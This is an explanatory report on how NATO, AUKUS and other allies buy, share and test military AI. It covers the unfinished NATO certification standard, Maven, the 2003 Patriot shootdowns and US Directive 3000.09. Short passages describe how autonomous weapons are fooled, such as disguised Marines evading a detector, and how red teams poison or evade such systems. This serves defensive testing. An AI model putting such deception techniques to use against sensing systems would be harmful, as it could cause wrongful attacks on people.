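In October 2022 the defence ministers created the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to put the principles into practice. Each country nominates one member, who can come from government, a university, a company or civil society. NATO announced that the board's first task would be a "user-friendly" certification standard for responsible AI, with quality controls and ways to reduce risk.

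The standard was to be a process standard, examining how an organisation builds and checks its software. An assessor might ask whether A had recorded the conditions of its tests, but wouldn't necessarily say how accurate the software had to be. That makes sense for an alliance whose members buy very different systems. The standard would also have given B's officer much of what is on the list above.

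The board first met on 7 February 2023 to start work, and NATO (2023) said the standard was due by the end of the year. On 28 November, a NATO assistant secretary general still expected it to be ready on time, according to C4ISRNET's *NATO to update artificial intelligence strategy amid new threats* (2023).

The later sources cited here do not show that NATO finished the standard. In May 2024 a NATO adviser gave a public presentation on the alliance's AI policy, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), and her list of milestones included the board's creation but no finished standard. According to the revised strategy, released two months later, NATO still had to learn what certification services and skilled testers existed before it could recommend best practices. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026), updated on 30 November 2026, records the start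 of work in February 2023 but not its completion. The same page lists a catalogue of products and a web portal, so NATO would probably have listed a finished standard too.

NATO probably never published the standard, and there is no evidence that anyone has used it to certify a system. An internal draft may exist. The board's founding text requires the people who run AI projects at NATO to periodically assess their own compliance with the principles, so some kind of checklist may well be in use. But NATO meant the standard to reassure companies and the public, and it can't do much to reassure them if it is unpublished.

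The delay has a few plausible causes. ChatGPT had appeared only about two months before the board first met, and a standard designed for software that recognises vehicles doesn't easily fit a model that can write an intelligence summary. Nguyen listed rapid technical change, which was outpacing rules and standards, among NATO's main challenges. The board also had to satisfy nominees from every member while ensuring its work did "not raise unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly, in the words of its founding text.

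Finishing the standard would not have solved the problem of A and B, because NATO members may choose whether to use it. NATO requires only its own bodies to comply "once issued", so neither country would have to certify anything unless the software belonged to NATO itself. The board has operated, and NATO still lists it as active. NATO has adopted the requirement that its bodies comply, but the standard itself is still a proposal.

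### Has buying outrun assurance?

On 25 March 2025, NATO's communications agency (NCIA) completed the purchase of a version of Maven, a targeting system, for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) lists uses that include combining intelligence, targeting and planning, with the help of large language models. The agency took six months from defining its requirements to buying the system, making this one of the fastest purchases in NATO's history.

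NATO saved time partly by not holding a competition. Its officials told Janes (2025) that the allies had agreed to buy from Palantir alone, and that nine member countries were already using Maven. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025) called the six-month timeline "insane by defence standards". The analyst said software usually takes years to buy, certify and deploy, and is out of date by the time it arrives.

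The Joint Warfare Centre trained its staff in August 2025 to bring Maven into the exercises they run (Joint Warfare Centre, 2025). A NATO admiral told Janes that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us", and that people needed to be careful about how data went in and out. Maven reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026. The US colonel in charge said the authorisation covered "everything, including exercises, missions and activities" (Rozouvan, 2026, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*). His team had eight people, according to AFCEA's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*.

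Maven met all of the command's requirements and received full security accreditation for classified networks. This accreditation is different from the missing certification. As MRU explains, a NATO authority confirms that a system protects information properly, through measures such as encryption, access controls and security clearances for staff. Accreditation can establish that Russia is unlikely to read the target list, but not that the list contains the right targets.

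The public accounts of the June milestone contain no error rates and no mention of an assessment by the review board. The command's own requirements may still have covered accuracy, and NATO could draw on the US military's years of experience with Maven.

There is a reasonable case for buying Maven before setting a standard for it. A person still has to act on what Maven suggests, and officers learn its faults mainly by working with it. A certificate for one version would go out of date quickly. The alternative was often a mixture of spreadsheets, chat messages and incompatible national databases, which nobody had certified as safe either. Waiting for a standard can also lead to deaths if it keeps a useful warning from reaching the troops.

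But this is a reason for a quick, repeatable check, which is roughly what a process standard offers, rather than no check at all. On the public record, NATO has clearly been faster at buying AI than at assuring it. It went from requirement to full use of Maven in 21 months, but has had 46 months for the standard.

Buying new technology quickly is now official NATO policy. At their 2025 summit in The Hague, NATO's leaders endorsed the Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which aims to get new technology from the market into the armed forces within 24 months. According to NATO, the plan will help members commit resources and "accept risk". NATO also promises "standards of approval" that build trust in new products, so it evidently recognizes that speed requires some form of checking.

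Some of that checking has begun. NATO's test range for uncrewed systems in Latvia started its first testing campaign in March 2026. In July the leaders announced a marketplace for counter-drone equipment that NATO has tested and found compatible with its own systems. The adoption plan has been endorsed, but whether it meets its 24-month target depends on 32 national procurement offices. Testing a drone interceptor is easier than testing Maven, because everyone can see whether the interceptor hit the drone.

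### The AUKUS trials

AUKUS is a security partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in 2021. It is best known for a plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, but its second part, Pillar II, covers AI, autonomy and other advanced technology. Under Pillar II the three countries have exchanged both AI models and the targets those models find.

The first trial took place in April 2023 at Upavon in southern England. The partners' drones and ground vehicles worked as a swarm to detect and track real armoured vehicles. The teams exchanged models between countries, so that one ally's software could run on another's equipment, and retrained models while the drones were in the air. The governments described both as world firsts.

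B is much better off receiving the model than a finished target, because it can run the model on pictures of its own roads and measure how often it is wrong there. The risk for A is that B's engineers, and anyone who hacks them, may learn how to fool the model.

In-flight retraining is useful because enemies adapt. If tanks appear under a new kind of netting, engineers can label some new pictures, adjust the model and send it back to the drones within hours. But the earlier tests did not cover the retrained model. Suppose the old model found 60% of netted tanks and wrongly flagged 2% of other vehicles, while the retrained one finds 90% and wrongly flags 5%. If one vehicle in 20 is a tank, the share of flags that are correct falls from about 61% to about 49%. An ally told only that the update "finds far more tanks" would be right to install it on a reconnaissance drone, but might be wrong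 to connect it to a weapon.

A second trial, in South Australia in late 2023, exposed robotic ground vehicles to jamming and other attacks to find their weaknesses. In early 2024 the partners took AI and autonomous systems to a large US Army experiment in California, where they tried to shorten the time between detecting a target and responding to it. The governments announced that systems from different countries had worked together, but they did not publish error rates or say which attacks had succeeded. Secrecy about weaknesses is understandable, but it means outsiders can tell only that the exchange is technically possible.

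The step closest to everyday use involves submarine hunting. In December 2023 the three AUKUS defence ministers said they were deploying common AI algorithms on systems including the P-8 patrol aircraft, which all three countries fly, to process sound from each other's sonobuoys, floating microphones that an aircraft drops into the sea. Submarine hunting is a good place to start because the countries' aircraft and buoys are similar, there are fewer civilians at sea than in a city, and a crew studies the result before anyone attacks.

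AUKUS survived a Pentagon review in 2025, and President Trump has backed the submarine plan. Pillar II has shown fewer results. Critics have long complained that it covers too many technologies and has no dedicated budget. The trials took place in 2023 and 2024, and it is unclear whether ordinary units now exchange or retrain models as the scientists did at Upavon. Ministers have endorsed routine exchange of models as an aim, and the shared sonobuoy software had at least begun to enter operational use.

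### Other groups of allies

The Pentagon started the AI Partnership for Defense in September 2020 with 12 other countries, including Israel, Japan, South Korea and Finland, and it later grew to 16. It was useful because no existing alliance had all of them as members. Officials met regularly to compare their approaches to ethics, data and preparing their forces for AI, but the partnership produced no public standard that members had to meet. The Pentagon also wrote interactive guides to responsible AI for its own project managers, and an official told Breaking Defense in late 2024 that versions for other users, including foreign allies, had been released or were coming. Project managers in allied countries could follow these guides without waiting for NATO's board.

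The Five Eyes countries (the three AUKUS members plus Canada and New Zealand) have exchanged defence research for decades. In a 2018 exercise at Jervis Bay in Australia, their scientists tested a control station that combined software from several of the countries and could direct uncrewed vehicles in the air, on land and at sea. So the AUKUS trials built on earlier work. In 2024 cyber agencies from all five countries issued joint advice on deploying AI systems securely. The advice counts as endorsed because nobody has to follow it.

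The European Union's one legally binding rule bars its European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research, from supporting lethal autonomous weapons that could strike people without meaningful human control over the choice of target and the attack. The rule has applied to every grant since 2021, but it covers only the fund's money, so a member state can still develop such a weapon with its own. The EU's defence agency also published a paper on trustworthy military AI in 2025, whose recommendations remain proposals.

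### Proposals for a wider technology alliance

In 2020 and 2021, several American groups argued that democracies needed something bigger than these separate arrangements. A CNAS report proposed a technology alliance of ten countries and the European Union. Jared Cohen and Richard Fontaine suggested a "T-12" of leading "techno-democracies" that would include India and Israel. The National Security Commission on AI wanted an Emerging Technology Coalition to coordinate standards, research and export controls. It also wanted an Atlantic-Pacific Security Technology Partnership to help allied armed forces and intelligence agencies work together.

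The case for a wider group is strongest in the Pacific. NATO's standards don't cover Japan or South Korea, although American forces would probably fight beside them in a war there. One common framework for sharing models and test results would replace separate agreements between every pair of allies, of which 12 countries would need 66.

No government created any of these bodies in the form proposed. In 2021 the United States and the EU set up a Trade and Technology Council, which dealt with civilian technology. Its work on AI included an agreed list of definitions that armed forces could also use, but its last ministerial meeting was in April 2024. In December 2025 the United States and several allies signed the Pax Silica declaration on secure supplies of chips and minerals for AI, which resembles the economic half of the commission's idea. The military half was divided between AUKUS and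 NATO, and a single technology alliance for defence remains a proposal.

This may have been the sensible outcome, since twelve governments with different enemies, export industries and laws would have spent years on membership and voting rules. Three close allies with a common language were running each other's software in flight within two years of announcing AUKUS. But the countries left out also need to fight beside those three.

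### Would a bloc make rivalry worse?

China's foreign ministry has accused the AUKUS governments of a "Cold War mentality". A technology alliance of democracies would look to Beijing like an attempt to keep China behind, and it would partly be one, since coordinated export controls were among its purposes. If allied forces also connect their sensors and weapons, Chinese commanders have less time to react and more reason to fear a surprise attack, as in the faster version of Schelling's game.

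The force of this objection depends on what the allies share. If they exchange test methods and fault reports, their weapons have fewer accidents, which also benefits China. Connecting one ally's targeting model to another's rockets is much more threatening. An alliance could start by exchanging only test methods and fault reports and tell China so, although testing also makes weapons more effective, and Chinese generals would notice that.

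Shared software creates its own risk. If ten armies use the same model and it mistakes a type of fuel lorry for a missile launcher, all ten will make the same mistake. An officer who asked an ally to check the identification would get the same wrong answer.

### Export controls

American law treats sending technical data about weapons to another country as an export, even if that country is an ally. An American engineer who sends a targeting model to a British colleague may need a licence from the State Department, and the colleague may need permission to pass it to an Australian. Getting these approvals is slow for a jet engine and nearly unworkable for software that engineers retrain in an afternoon.

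Since September 2024 the United States has exempted much of its defence trade with Australia and Britain from these licences. The exemption covers only approved companies and organisations, and technologies on an excluded list still need licences. Most other NATO members remain under the older rules, although Canada has long had its own exemption. In the rocket example, an American A could share its model far more easily with a British B than with a Polish one.

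The controls are meant to guard against theft. Each additional country that holds a model gives spies another place to steal it, and a rival with a copy can test disguises against it until one works. A fair compromise would be to relax the controls on test results before those on models. B could then learn where A's software fails without getting the software, though even a list of failures would be valuable to an enemy.

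### Can Europe rely on American software?

Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) noted that NATO members were already arguing about American tariffs, Ukraine and the future of the alliance when NATO bought Maven. Relations have since worsened. Ynetnews' *France moves to cut Palantir ties in tech sovereignty push* reports that American limits on foreign access to some advanced AI models increased European fears of dependence. Ukraine then had trouble accessing Starshield, the military satellite network of the US company SpaceX.

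Palantir responded in October 2026 that it could not shut off NATO's system, according to Euronews' *Palantir vows NATO AI system has no ‘kill switch’ after Starlink row* (2026). Even if that is true, it addresses only the fear of a direct shutdown. Without new models or repairs, the system would keep running but become less useful every month, and the US government could pressure the company without any switch.

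European governments have reacted in very different ways:

- **Germany** has left Palantir off its shortlist for a military data platform. A person familiar with the plans told Reuters that the remaining options would do about 80% of what is needed within a year, in The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*.
- **France** is building its own system, Arcadia, and wants a version ready for use in the field by mid-2027.
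- **The Netherlands** uses some Palantir software and wants a European replacement within two years.
- **Denmark** signed a seven-year deal that included Maven and is now looking for local alternatives, as Euronews (2026) reported in June.
- **Poland** signed a contract for Maven in November 2026, according to Adamowski (2026), in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*. The deal is worth $300 million and covers every branch of the armed forces, as Udinmwen (2026), in *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*, reported.

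Part of the German objection to Palantir concerns access to data. Thomas Daum, the head of Germany's cyber defence, said it was inconceivable for now "to grant industry staff access to the national database." This objection would apply even if Palantir were not American. The other part is specific to the United States. A Polish general who expects American troops to help defend his country may reasonably see more danger in using different software from theirs.

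NATO's top commander, an American, told Reuters that he had yet to find anything that could combine such varied data as flexibly as Maven. Some European officials agree that nothing made in Europe matches its scale or operational experience. France and Germany have at most endorsed a joint rival, signing a declaration in 2026 to examine a "European sovereign digital backbone" with Arcadia as a starting point. But internal German notes show that Berlin fears swapping dependence on an American company for dependence on a French one, and Brussels refused to fund Arcadia as a project of common interest, according to The Next Web's *Berlin fears France’s Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*.

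If these plans succeed, a French system will soon have to pass targets through a German one to a Polish one that runs Maven. This could be manageable, since armies have used different radios and rifles for decades by agreeing on frequencies and ammunition. Having several suppliers would also reduce the risk that every ally makes the same mistake at once. But the receiving officer would depend even more on a common label that states what the software found, who checked the finding and where the software had been tested. NATO can require such a label without choosing the software, and its review board would be an obvious body to write it.

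## How is an autonomous weapon tested, and why is it hard?

A label that states where an ally tested its software is only as useful as the tests. Armed forces usually test an autonomous weapon in stages. They define its task, check its data and software, run it in a simulator, try it on a range, have ordinary crews use it, and monitor it after it enters service. These stages expose many faults, but no military can run enough trials to rule out rare failures, and an enemy will look for conditions that nobody tested.

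### From a written task to a weapon in service

Suppose an army wants a drone that operates without a radio link and hunts military trucks along a road. "Attack military trucks" is too vague to test. A testable requirement might be that, by day and on open roads, the drone finds at least 90% of trucks of seven listed types and attacks no more than one in 1,000 other vehicles. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), an advisory handbook for American testers, lists vague, incomplete and untestable requirements among common problems.

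With a clear requirement, testers can verify the drone, which means checking that it meets its specification. Validation means checking that it is fit for the job it will do. A drone that recognises all seven trucks without error meets its specification, but it isn't fit for a war in which the enemy moves ammunition in delivery vans and an aid agency drives old army trucks. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) similarly warns that a system's technical scores may not match its performance in operations.

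Testers then check the data and the software. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which American test programmes must follow, developers train a model on one set of data and tune it on another. They share a third set with the testers so that both measure performance in the same way. The testers withhold a fourth set, which includes some faulty inputs and some kinds of examples missing from the training data. They withhold it because a developer who has seen the test data can build a model that scores well on it but may not work well in actual use.

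Training a model twice on the same data can produce two models that behave differently. Engineers may also have to compress a model to fit a drone's small computer, which can change the model's output. Testers therefore need to check the exact version that the drone will run.

In a simulator, engineers can run that version through a million attacks in fog, under jamming, or with a school bus behind the truck. They can also mix real and simulated testing, for example by flying the drone over an empty range while feeding its computer simulated trucks.

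Live trials usually build up from flights without a warhead to attacks with real explosives. The US Air Force is testing its uncrewed combat jets in phases. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reported that one had fired an air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert and that a validation event would follow in December. A launch like this shows that the aircraft and the missile work together, but testers need other trials to find out whether the software would pick the right target.

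In operational trials, ordinary soldiers use the weapon in conditions as close to war as the testers can arrange. The Department of Defense wants to know whether users can predict what a system will do, including outside the conditions it was built for, and whether they notice strange behaviour in time to react. With a drone that flies out of radio contact, the user's main decision comes before launch. A good trial would therefore include some roads where the drone shouldn't be used and record how many officers launch it anyway.

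Monitoring continues after the weapon enters service, because its camera images may start to differ from the training images when winter comes or the enemy changes its camouflage. American programmes have to decide in advance what would trigger new tests, and testers have to support ways to return a system to an earlier version or a safer mode. A drone that explodes on its target destroys most of the evidence, so monitoring works only if the drone can send data back first or something else films the strike.

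### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the drone has a probability *p* of attacking the wrong thing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no wrong attack in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find how high *p* could plausibly be after a perfect record, statisticians usually look for the value at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, *p*, is about 3/*n*.

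| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at 20 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 5 days |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 50 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | about 4 years |

A drone that attacks the wrong target on average once in 40 missions would still have about an 8% chance of passing all of 100 trials. If the drone fails one trial, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the army would need some 47,000 trials to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

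Real trials are much smaller. In a 2026 American competition for small attack drones, military operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 types, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). That is about 81 sorties per type, so a perfect record for one type would have shown only that its failure rate was below about 3.7%. The competition tested drones and their operators, not software that selects targets. Such software would need more trials because its mistakes could kill civilians.

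Small trials are still good at finding common faults, because a company doesn't need statistics to see that most of its drones are falling short. In the first round of the competition, only 24% of the drones reached 10 kilometres. In the second, all 11 types that flew the long-distance test reached 15 kilometres.

Even 30,000 clean trials are little evidence of how a drone will perform in conditions that the trials left out. Suppose the army ran them all on dry roads, where the drone attacks the wrong vehicle once in 100,000 missions, but in snow it does so once in 50. If a tenth of its wartime missions are in snow, the overall rate is about 1 in 500, which is 20 times the bound that the tests seemed to establish.

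Testers can add conditions such as snow, but there are too many to test them all. If ten things can vary, such as light, rain, road surface and traffic, and each has five possible settings, there are nearly 10 million combinations. The Department of Defense estimates that a realistic number for an autonomous system is billions to trillions. A conventional weapon relies on a trained person to notice unusual situations and adjust, whereas an autonomous weapon relies on its software, and engineers often can't predict from a physical model how a learned component will respond.

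### How war differs from the test range

Soldiers often use weapons in ways their designers didn't plan. American engineers built the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb, to hit stationary targets, and aircrews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. The Department of Defense expects commanders to find new uses for autonomous systems too, but these systems have no crew on board to work out new techniques. The department's handbook gives the example of an autonomous ground vehicle designed for well-marked American roads that an army then needs in Britain, where people drive on the left.

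Enemy deception undermines the test statistics more than a change of weather does. The 3/*n* rule assumes that failures happen at random, but an enemy tries to cause them. If a certain pattern of tape on a truck's roof fools the drone, random tests may never include it, but once the enemy discovers it, every truck will have it. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 on the test range could then rise to nearly 100% at the front.

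Simple tricks can fool an autonomous system. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* describes a trial in which eight US Marines tried to approach a camera system designed to detect people. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another disguised himself as a fir tree. The system detected none of them. Engineers had trained it on people walking, and the Marines didn't need to know its code to beat it.

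Groups of machines can also fail in ways that no single machine does. Suppose each of 100 drones has a 1 in 1,000 chance per mission of mistaking a bus for a missile launcher. The chance that at least one of them makes this error is about 9.5% per mission, and if the drones share targets automatically, all of them may then attack the bus. Tests of individual drones wouldn't show this. A swarm of 20 also has 190 pairs of drones that might collide, duplicate each other's work or leave a target alone because each is programmed to defer to the other. Opposing patrols that trigger responses from each other are even harder to test, since neither side has the other's software.

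Updates create a further problem because the old trials didn't cover the new version. The models that the AUKUS partners retrained in flight had this problem. An army that updates its drones every week can't run 30,000 new trials each time. It can automatically repeat a standard set of old tests, which would show whether the new version has lost a skill but may not reveal mistakes that earlier versions didn't make.

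Some systems could keep learning while in use, so a test result would describe them only as they were when tested. The Department of Defense says such systems are not yet widespread. In its example, a vehicle that got stuck on fallen branches might learn to avoid everything brown. Such a system can also "forget" its original training for rare but important situations.

### What went wrong with Patriot in 2003?

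Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and uses software to classify them by how they fly. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success.

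Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing the three people aboard. In a third incident, the pilot of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot unit for an enemy one and fired on it.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. It had just begun its descent when Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, and launched an interceptor in what they believed was self-defence. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found a series of contributing causes:

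- The software's criteria covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, instead of the few that Iraq might have had. They were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.
- The Tornado's identification system, which should automatically answer a coded radio signal, did not respond. A power failure had probably disabled it without triggering a warning in the cockpit.
- The Patriot unit had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
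- Part of the unit's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
- The army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at recognising false alarms.

If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. FlightGlobal also reports that the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. Accounts differ on how long they had to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds, perhaps because it counts from a later moment.

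About ten days later, Patriot's software classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and a unit shot it down.

Patriot's friendly-fire rate looks very high or very low depending on whether it is measured per engagement or per flight. Hawley, whose team at the Army Research Laboratory investigated the shootdowns, counts 11 engagements by American units, two of which hit friendly aircraft, or 18%. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. To show in advance that the rate was no higher than that, testers would have needed about 60,000 flights without a friendly shootdown, more than took place in the war. The Defense Science Board points out that 60 Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error could kill someone.

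The panel also found that the army had set Patriot up for a heavier missile attack than it faced in Iraq. Largely automatic operation made sense for such an attack, because a crew would have no time to consider each object. But in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged, so false alarms mattered far more.

Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had already shown the software misclassifying aircraft. The developers did not fully correct this in later versions, and the information didn't reach crew training. Everyone assumed that the operators would catch the errors, and nobody tested this assumption. The identification system had also performed badly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board said it was puzzled that this had never led to a proper fix.

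Patriot's failure was one of validation more than verification. The hardware and interceptors worked, but the army never established whether the software and a real crew could together tell friend from enemy in crowded airspace. Surveys and cadet experiments on automation bias have since measured how often people accept a machine's bad advice. Patriot's crews had been taught to accept the system's advice, so it would be unfair to blame them alone.

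The army then upgraded the software and tested it with a unit in 2006. Hawley's team helped evaluate the test and found that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent. The unit had also completed its training events without reaching the required standard, which made it hard to tell whether the new software worked well. According to Hawley, the request to release the upgrade mostly ignored these problems. He specializes in human performance and might be expected to stress it, but the science board separately recommended giving operators more control.

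### Testing software that writes plans

Language models inside command software are harder to test than a truck detector, which is either right or wrong about each picture. A planning tool might write hundreds of attack plans, many of which would work, and it may write another if an officer rephrases the request. Somebody with experience has to judge each plan. The Pentagon's 2024 manual doesn't apply to generative AI, but officials promised to extend it once suitable test procedures matured.

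The US Air Force has published results from a series of experiments called DASH, in which companies' AI tools and military staff solved the same planning problems. In the second experiment, in summer 2025, staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The tools were about 400 times faster per plan. However, Major General Robert Claude told reporters that not all of the tools' plans would have worked. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his caution with the Air Force's enthusiastic press release from a few days earlier.

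The third experiment showed a much more striking difference between the tools and human staff. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley), an official account, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the staff's. The staff took around 19 minutes, and the tools took less than one. The organisers saw no hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce.

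These numbers have to be read in context, much of which the colonel in charge provided in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the staff problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting navy ship, put them under time pressure, and gave them about 20 pages of new material to remember. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. Meanwhile, the company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The data was an unclassified substitute for real data, and people added the effects of weather by hand.

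The 97% is also the best score among several tools, and the best score in a group is usually partly due to luck. Suppose six tools were equally good, each with a 90% chance of producing a valid plan, and each wrote 30 plans. There would be about a 70% chance that at least one of them scored 97% or higher. Neither account gives the number of plans, so we can't tell how much luck mattered here. A fair test would give the winning tool a new set of problems.

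The experiment shows convincingly that such tools are fast and that good preparation can make them accurate, but it doesn't show that they beat an experienced staff at familiar work. The colonel said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that writing options is only one of 13 steps toward a plan that forces can carry out.

### Partial remedies

Testers can learn far more from a limited number of trials by choosing the conditions carefully. In the earlier example of ten conditions with five settings each, testing every combination would take about 10 million trials, but a few dozen are enough to include every *pair* of settings, such as snow with low sun or heavy traffic with jamming. These trials could still miss a fault that appears only when snow, low sun and a parked bus coincide, and they can't cover a condition that nobody thought to list.

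Simulation can fill some of the gaps if engineers check it against live tests. They might run the same 200 attacks on the range and in the simulator. If the drone misses 12% of the time on the range and 4% in the simulator, the simulator is too easy. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, insists on live data to validate digital models and keep them up to date. But engineers most want a simulator for rare and dangerous events, where they have the least live data to check it against. If the simulator is wrong about one situation in 1,000, even a billion simulated runs without a failure can't show that the real failure rate is below one in 1,000.

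Red-teaming tests more directly whether a weapon can be deceived. A team plays the enemy and tries to fool, jam or hack it. The Department of Defense requires testers to try to poison a system's data, evade its detection and extract information from it. A few inventive Marines may find more weaknesses in an afternoon than 1,000 routine flights would reveal. If a red team finds nothing, the weapon may be robust, or the team may have lacked time or imagination. An enemy with a captured drone and six months to study it will probably find more than the red team did.

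Run-time limits are meant to contain the damage when the main software makes a mistake, as it sometimes will. A separate, simple program can block the weapon's release outside a marked area or after a set time. Testers can check such a program far more thoroughly than a neural network because it has only a few rules. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports on a Swedish drone that chose its own target but relied on a map drawn by people.

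A map like this can reduce wrongful attacks even if the software gets no better. Suppose the drone wrongly attacks one in 1,000 civilian vehicles it sees. On a road with 1,000 of them, the army should expect one wrongful attack. If the map keeps the drone over a stretch with ten, the expected number falls to 0.01. But the limit controls only where the drone attacks, and a gas station or refugee convoy could be inside the line. An enemy who fakes satellite navigation signals may also make the drone miscalculate its location and apply the limit in the wrong place.

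With staged fielding, an army gives a weapon more freedom as evidence builds. A drone's software might first run in the background while a pilot makes every decision, so engineers can compare its choices with the pilot's. Next it could propose targets for approval, and later attack on its own in places with few civilians. If 500 drones each flew 60 missions with the software in the background, the army would have 30,000 trials under real conditions at little extra cost.

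Jin and Kapusta (2025) have proposed a framework for the Pentagon to organise the evidence from such a programme. Developers and testers would support specific claims about a system with evidence throughout its life. For the truck drone, one claim might be that it doesn't attack buses in snow. An officer could then see that the claim rests on 40 flights with an old version of the software. Organising weak evidence can make it look stronger than it is, so someone independent still has to read it.

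Staged fielding takes time, and an army losing ground because of jamming may decide it can't wait. The background missions would also be flown where pilots can control the drone by radio, while the army wants autonomy mainly for places where they can't. The 30,000 trials could therefore leave out the jammed and heavily defended roads where the drone would first have to choose a target on its own.

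## Which testing rules exist, and whom do they bind?

No treaty sets out how to test an autonomous weapon. The rules are national, so each government binds only its own forces and can usually change the rules or exempt a weapon from them. The United States has published the most detailed set. Treaty law also requires more than 170 countries to check that new weapons are lawful, though few are known to have a working procedure for doing so.

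### The American directive

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The new version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to every part of the department and to weapons with or without AI. It does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed vehicles.

Every weapon the directive covers must go through realistic tests of its hardware and software. Together with training, these tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work against an enemy who adapts. The directive doesn't set a numerical standard for that confidence. An official could decide that 100 trials without a failure are enough, although a weapon with a 3% failure rate could produce that record. One of the department's under secretaries is supposed to oversee work on minimum reliability thresholds, but none seem to be public.

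Other requirements are easier to check. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request instructions. Testers must show that engineers can quickly reprogram it if it behaves in unintended ways, and they must test whether later software changes have weakened critical safety features. The definition of failure covers operator mistakes, jamming and decoys as well as broken parts. Patriot failed in 2003 by that definition, even though its interceptors hit what the crews aimed at.

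The directive is much vaguer about the role of people. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that this phrase never appeared in the older policy, and it isn't in the 2023 version either. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reads the standard to mean that commanders and operators must be able to intervene in a system and override it when necessary. The directive doesn't quite go that far, because it treats weapons that operators can override as one type of autonomous weapon and allows for others. The truck-hunting drone with no radio link could therefore comply if an officer set sensible limits before launch.

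That drone would need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again from three before entering service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, that the testing suits the harm a mistaken attack could do, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

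Some weapons are exempt from this senior review:

- weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected
- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment and not people
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or ships, again by targeting equipment
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers.

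The exemptions make sense for ship-mounted guns that shoot down missiles. But a Patriot battery guarding an air base would probably qualify too, and Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft. The testing rules still apply to an exempt weapon, but these senior officials don't have to look at the results.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", which Human Rights Watch (2023) calls a significant loophole. The waiver doesn't remove the separate duties to test the weapon and have lawyers examine it. But the directive sets no end date for a waiver and doesn't require the department to publish it.

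The directive's testing rules are in operation, but the public record doesn't establish that the senior review has been used. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or the department had granted waivers. The Pentagon publishes no list of later reviews. Congress now requires notice of any change to the directive and annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, so some legislators probably know more than the public does.

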